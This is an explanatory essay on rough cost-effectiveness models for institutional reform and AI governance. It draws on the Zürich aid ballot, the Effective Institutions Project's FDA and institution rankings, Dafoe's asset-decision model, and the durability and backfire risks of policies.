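The group tested this model on a campaign in Zürich. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, launched a ballot initiative to increase the city's foreign aid and direct it towards cost-effective programmes. In 2019, 70 per cent of voters approved a modified version, which roughly doubled the aid budget to about $8 million a year. The charity had put the chance of success at 9 per cent while fundraising, and the chance of such a change without the campaign was close to zero.

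The model measured the benefit in *wellbeing-adjusted life years*, where one unit is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The estimate for Zürich was 40 to 10,000 units for every $100,000 spent, with a median of 1,600. For the same money, the medians were 400 for cash transfers to poor people and 4,000 for preventing malaria. The Zürich range is very wide, even though the analysts knew the city, the budget and the text of the law. Even the cost was hard to predict. The campaign planned to spend $100,000 but spent about $220,000.

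The *generic-strategy* model is for someone who knows an institution only in outline and wants a rough upper limit on what improving it could achieve. For a catastrophic risk, the calculation is

reduction in risk = total risk × share the institution can influence × improvement × share that would not happen anyway

If the total risk of a catastrophe is 5 per cent, and an institution can influence 10 per cent of that risk, its share is 0.5 percentage points. If better decisions would remove 5 per cent of that share, and half of the improvement would happen anyway, the reduction in total risk is 5% × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125 percentage points, or a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

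The Effective Institutions Project applied this model to the FDA, which oversees food safety as well as drugs. The project considered *existential risk* over the next hundred years, meaning the risk of an event that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future potential.

| Source of risk | Chance over a century | Share the FDA could influence | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.0002% to 3% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.15 points |
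| Collapse of the food system | 0.005% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.005 points |
| Everything else | 1% to 16% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.016 points |

The highest results add up to 0.171 percentage points, or about a 1 in 600 chance that the FDA's actions decide humanity's future. The analysts thought 1 in 10,000 was more plausible. They guessed that reforms such as better emergency planning could remove 60 per cent of the FDA's share of the risk, and that about half of that reduction would happen without extra effort. They concluded that working with the FDA could reduce existential risk by at most about 0.05 percentage points, and more likely by 0.0001 to 0.001.

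These figures aren't quite consistent. A 1 in 10,000 chance is 0.01 percentage points, and 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 gives 0.003 points, three times the top of the likely range. The difference matters little compared with the other uncertainties, but it suggests that the analysts chose the likely range partly by judgement. The influence figures are also guesses. For pandemics, the analysts based them on how much the FDA's decisions mattered during covid.

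### What a rough model can rule out

Disagreements about each input can multiply into a much larger disagreement about the answer. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, one analyst might put the total risk anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, the institution's share from 2 to 20 per cent and the improvement from 1 to 10 per cent. If half of the improvement would happen anyway, these three tenfold ranges produce a thousandfold range in the answer, from 0.0001 to 0.1 percentage points.

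The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each tenfold range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the answer is about 54-fold (10 to the power √3). But someone who overestimates an institution's influence may well also overestimate how easily it can improve, so the real range is probably between 54-fold and 1,000-fold.

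A model this rough can still rule out some options. If another institution could influence at most 0.01 per cent of the same risk, the reduction would be 0.00005 points even with the highest values for the other inputs. That is half the lowest estimate for the first institution. An error in the figure for total risk would affect both institutions equally, which makes the comparison safer. The model can also help someone decide what to investigate next. Learning that none of the improvement would happen anyway, instead of half, would only double the estimate, while better information about influence could change it tenfold.

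The generic model can't reliably rank institutions whose ranges overlap. In March 2022 the Effective Institutions Project applied it to 41 institutions, using more than 1,700 variables but only 250 to 300 hours of work. The top ten institutions accounted for over 70 per cent of the estimated possible reduction in existential risk. Seven institutions were in the top ten both for this and for human wellbeing over ten years: Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council and the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo. The analysts asked readers not to take the numbers literally.

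That concentration may be real, but guesswork could produce a similar one. If we multiplied three random inputs for each of 41 invented institutions, with each input drawn from a tenfold range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, the top ten would typically have about two-thirds of the total. Powerful, famous institutions may also be harder to influence because many people are already trying. Rankings can go out of date too. Anthropic, now one of the main developers of frontier AI, was not among the leading institutions named in the 2022 summary.

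In a later survey by the Effective Institutions Project, nearly half of the experts included the US president, Congress or both among the world's five most important institutions. But importance is only one part of leverage, and "the US government" is too broad a target to be useful. In his literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Matthijs Maas separates key actors from *key decisions*, which are choices that directly affect how well advanced AI turns out and are hard to reverse. Key actors are the people who make these decisions or strongly affect them. By this definition, a little-known official who drafts the definition of a frontier model could be a better person to approach than the president who signs it.

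### Preparing for decisions that nobody can foresee

It is hard to estimate how much an institution's decisions could improve when nobody knows what those decisions will be. Dafoe addresses this with a two-stage *asset-decision model* of research. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, trusted advisers and a shared understanding of the risks. Someone in power then uses them, perhaps years later, to make an important decision.

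He contrasts two ways of valuing a research grant. In the *product model*, the grant mainly buys an answer to a specific question, as when a government pays scientists to develop a vaccine. In the *field-building model*, it also pays to train researchers, bring in experts from other subjects and help capable people into influential jobs.

Dafoe estimated in 2020 that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than its written products. If he was right, a donor who counted only the written products would undervalue the research by a factor of five, or by a factor of two if the true share was 50 per cent. Dafoe offered no data for his estimate. He led a research centre in this field, so he knew the work well but also had a reason to think highly of its less visible benefits.

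He expected written products to matter more as problems became clearer and more urgent. His extreme example is drafting a constitution for an important new institution. By that reasoning, written products' share of the value has probably risen since 2020. For example, the companies that signed the White House accord now need someone to write minimum internal standards.

The field-building model is harder to test than the product model. A donor can eventually see that a paper failed if nobody uses it, but a researcher who has never advised anyone might still do so next year. The donor could at least check how many of the people they funded now work near important decisions, and whether anyone there asks for their advice. Dafoe suggests that concentrating on good research may still be best, because people gain expertise and credibility by doing it.

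### Who changed the outcome

When a campaign succeeds, several people or groups may fairly claim to have caused the result. Suppose an audit law needed a lawyer to draft it, a senator to sponsor it and a donor to fund the campaign. If the law would have failed had any one of them been missing, each can truthfully claim to have changed the outcome, but adding up their claims would count one law three times. If five groups lobbied for the law and any two would have been enough, no single group changed the outcome, although the five together did.

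Estimating how much one more participant would raise the chance of success is more useful for the next decision than asking who deserves the credit. That increase depends on what the others do, just as the chance of casting a deciding vote does. It was unusually easy to estimate in Zürich because nobody else was proposing a similar law. Field experiments like those with Brazilian mayors make it easier still, since the control group shows roughly what would have happened anyway, but a single national law can't have a control group.

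A success can also make a strategy look better than it was. The Zürich campaign won, but its organisers had given it about 1 chance in 11. If they were right, most similar campaigns in other cities would probably lose. People rarely write case studies of failed campaigns, so a donor may read only about successes like Zürich and expect too much.

### Attempts that make things worse

Some interventions backfire. Suppose a plan has a 20 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good, a 5 per cent chance of doing 30 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the chance of harm is really 7 per cent, the expected value falls to −0.1. Few people can tell a 5 per cent chance of a political backlash from a 7 per cent chance, so a plan that could do great harm needs an estimated expected value well above zero.

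A plan can also do harm even if it works as intended. The Effective Institutions Project warns that an institution could use better decision-making to benefit its own members or customers while harming everyone else. For example, a company with more accurate forecasts of its rivals' progress might use them to launch a risky model just before a competitor. Helping an institution pursue its goals more effectively is safest when those goals are already good for outsiders.

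A failed attempt can make a better one less likely to succeed later. Suppose a safety bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing this year, while a better-prepared bill would have a 30 per cent chance next year. If failure this year would leave legislators tired of the subject and cut next year's chance to 15 per cent, trying both times gives a total chance of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5 per cent, so it would be better to wait. If failure would cut next year's chance only to 25 per cent, the total would be 32.5 per cent and it would be worth trying now.

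Weak measures can also prevent stronger ones. *Advanced AI Governance* lists "empty" international institutions, such as the United Nations Forum on Forests, whose mandates may leave them little capacity to make or carry out policy. Governments can point to such a body when someone asks them to do more. Legislators could likewise treat the White House accord as a reason not to pass a law. But the accord could also help a later law work by producing experienced auditors.

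Fear of backfire is not always a good reason to wait. Maas cites a review of nearly 100 environmental cases, which found that fear of false alarms had often delayed action, even though false alarms were rare. An early failure also doesn't always spoil later attempts. In the mid-2000s, campaigners failed to get "killer robots" onto the disarmament agenda because others thought the idea too speculative, but governments began United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2014.

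### Whether a change outlasts its supporters

A change that depends on one person may end when that person leaves. If a policy has the same chance of ending each year, it lasts on average for

1 ÷ annual chance of ending

so a testing practice with a 25 per cent chance of ending each year will last about four years, while a law with a 2 per cent chance will last about 50. If both do the same good each year, the law is worth more than twelve times as much in total. The organisers of the Zürich campaign expected their law to last for 25 to 80 years. The Effective Institutions Project checked this estimate against the city's previous aid law, which had stood for nearly 50.

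American AI policy has been less durable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, created in the same period, survived with a changed mission and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had staff, expertise and working relationships with companies, which a new administration could use for its own purposes.

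International agreements can also depend on individuals. In September 1963, President Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. According to Maas's review, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was eager to accept. But Kennedy was assassinated that November, the Soviets distrusted similar offers from his successor, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964.

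### People in key posts, or the rules they work under

Kennedy's proposal seems to support the view that a few people in key posts matter most. Dafoe gives another example from the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, relied on the technical knowledge of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, almost stopped it. Dafoe thinks that Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, then distorted the plan and argued for it poorly.

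The opposing view is that rules and incentives matter more than who holds a post, because anyone in it faces the same pressures. Groves mistakenly convinced officials that the American nuclear monopoly would last a long time. His influence came from secrecy, which gave him control of information about the weapons and the world's uranium, so another general in his position might have had the same influence. A better advocate than Baruch might also have failed, since Stalin was already building a bomb and had little reason to trust a plan that let the Americans keep theirs for now.

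Dafoe accepts part of this argument. He describes *structural risks*, which arise without anyone being clearly negligent or malicious. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, climate change and new kinds of warfare, but nobody could have prevented all of this by persuading one car maker. Similarly, if competition pushes every AI company to shorten its safety tests, replacing one chief executive may change little.

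*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents. It used these deaths because their timing has little to do with the economy. Economic growth in the leaders' countries changed more afterwards than chance would explain, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

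National growth is very different from a decision to release an AI model, but the result suggests how the two views fit together. Rules determine how much the person in a post can change. If a chief executive can approve a launch alone, reaching that person or helping choose their successor may be worth a great deal of effort, but when several people must agree, changing the requirements they must all meet before a launch is likely to achieve more than persuading one of them.

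Decision-makers' own accounts are a poor guide to how much power they have. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) gave 12 decision-makers in North America and Europe a questionnaire of about 15 minutes and described them under invented names. Most felt able to change their organisations, even those in a national senate and a long-established religious congregation. Twelve people are too few to show how common that feeling is, and the researchers didn't test whether it was accurate. Almost all said that stakeholders could contact them, including a civil servant who refused to answer most of the questions to stay anonymous.

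These portraits are more useful for showing how one person decides whom to trust. "Cameron", a senator and former entrepreneur, relies on interest groups to understand complicated issues but asks each group who disagrees with it and why. If he later finds a major objection that a group didn't mention, he discounts its views. Someone hoping to persuade him should therefore begin with the best argument against their own proposal, though another senator might just want to know what local voters think.
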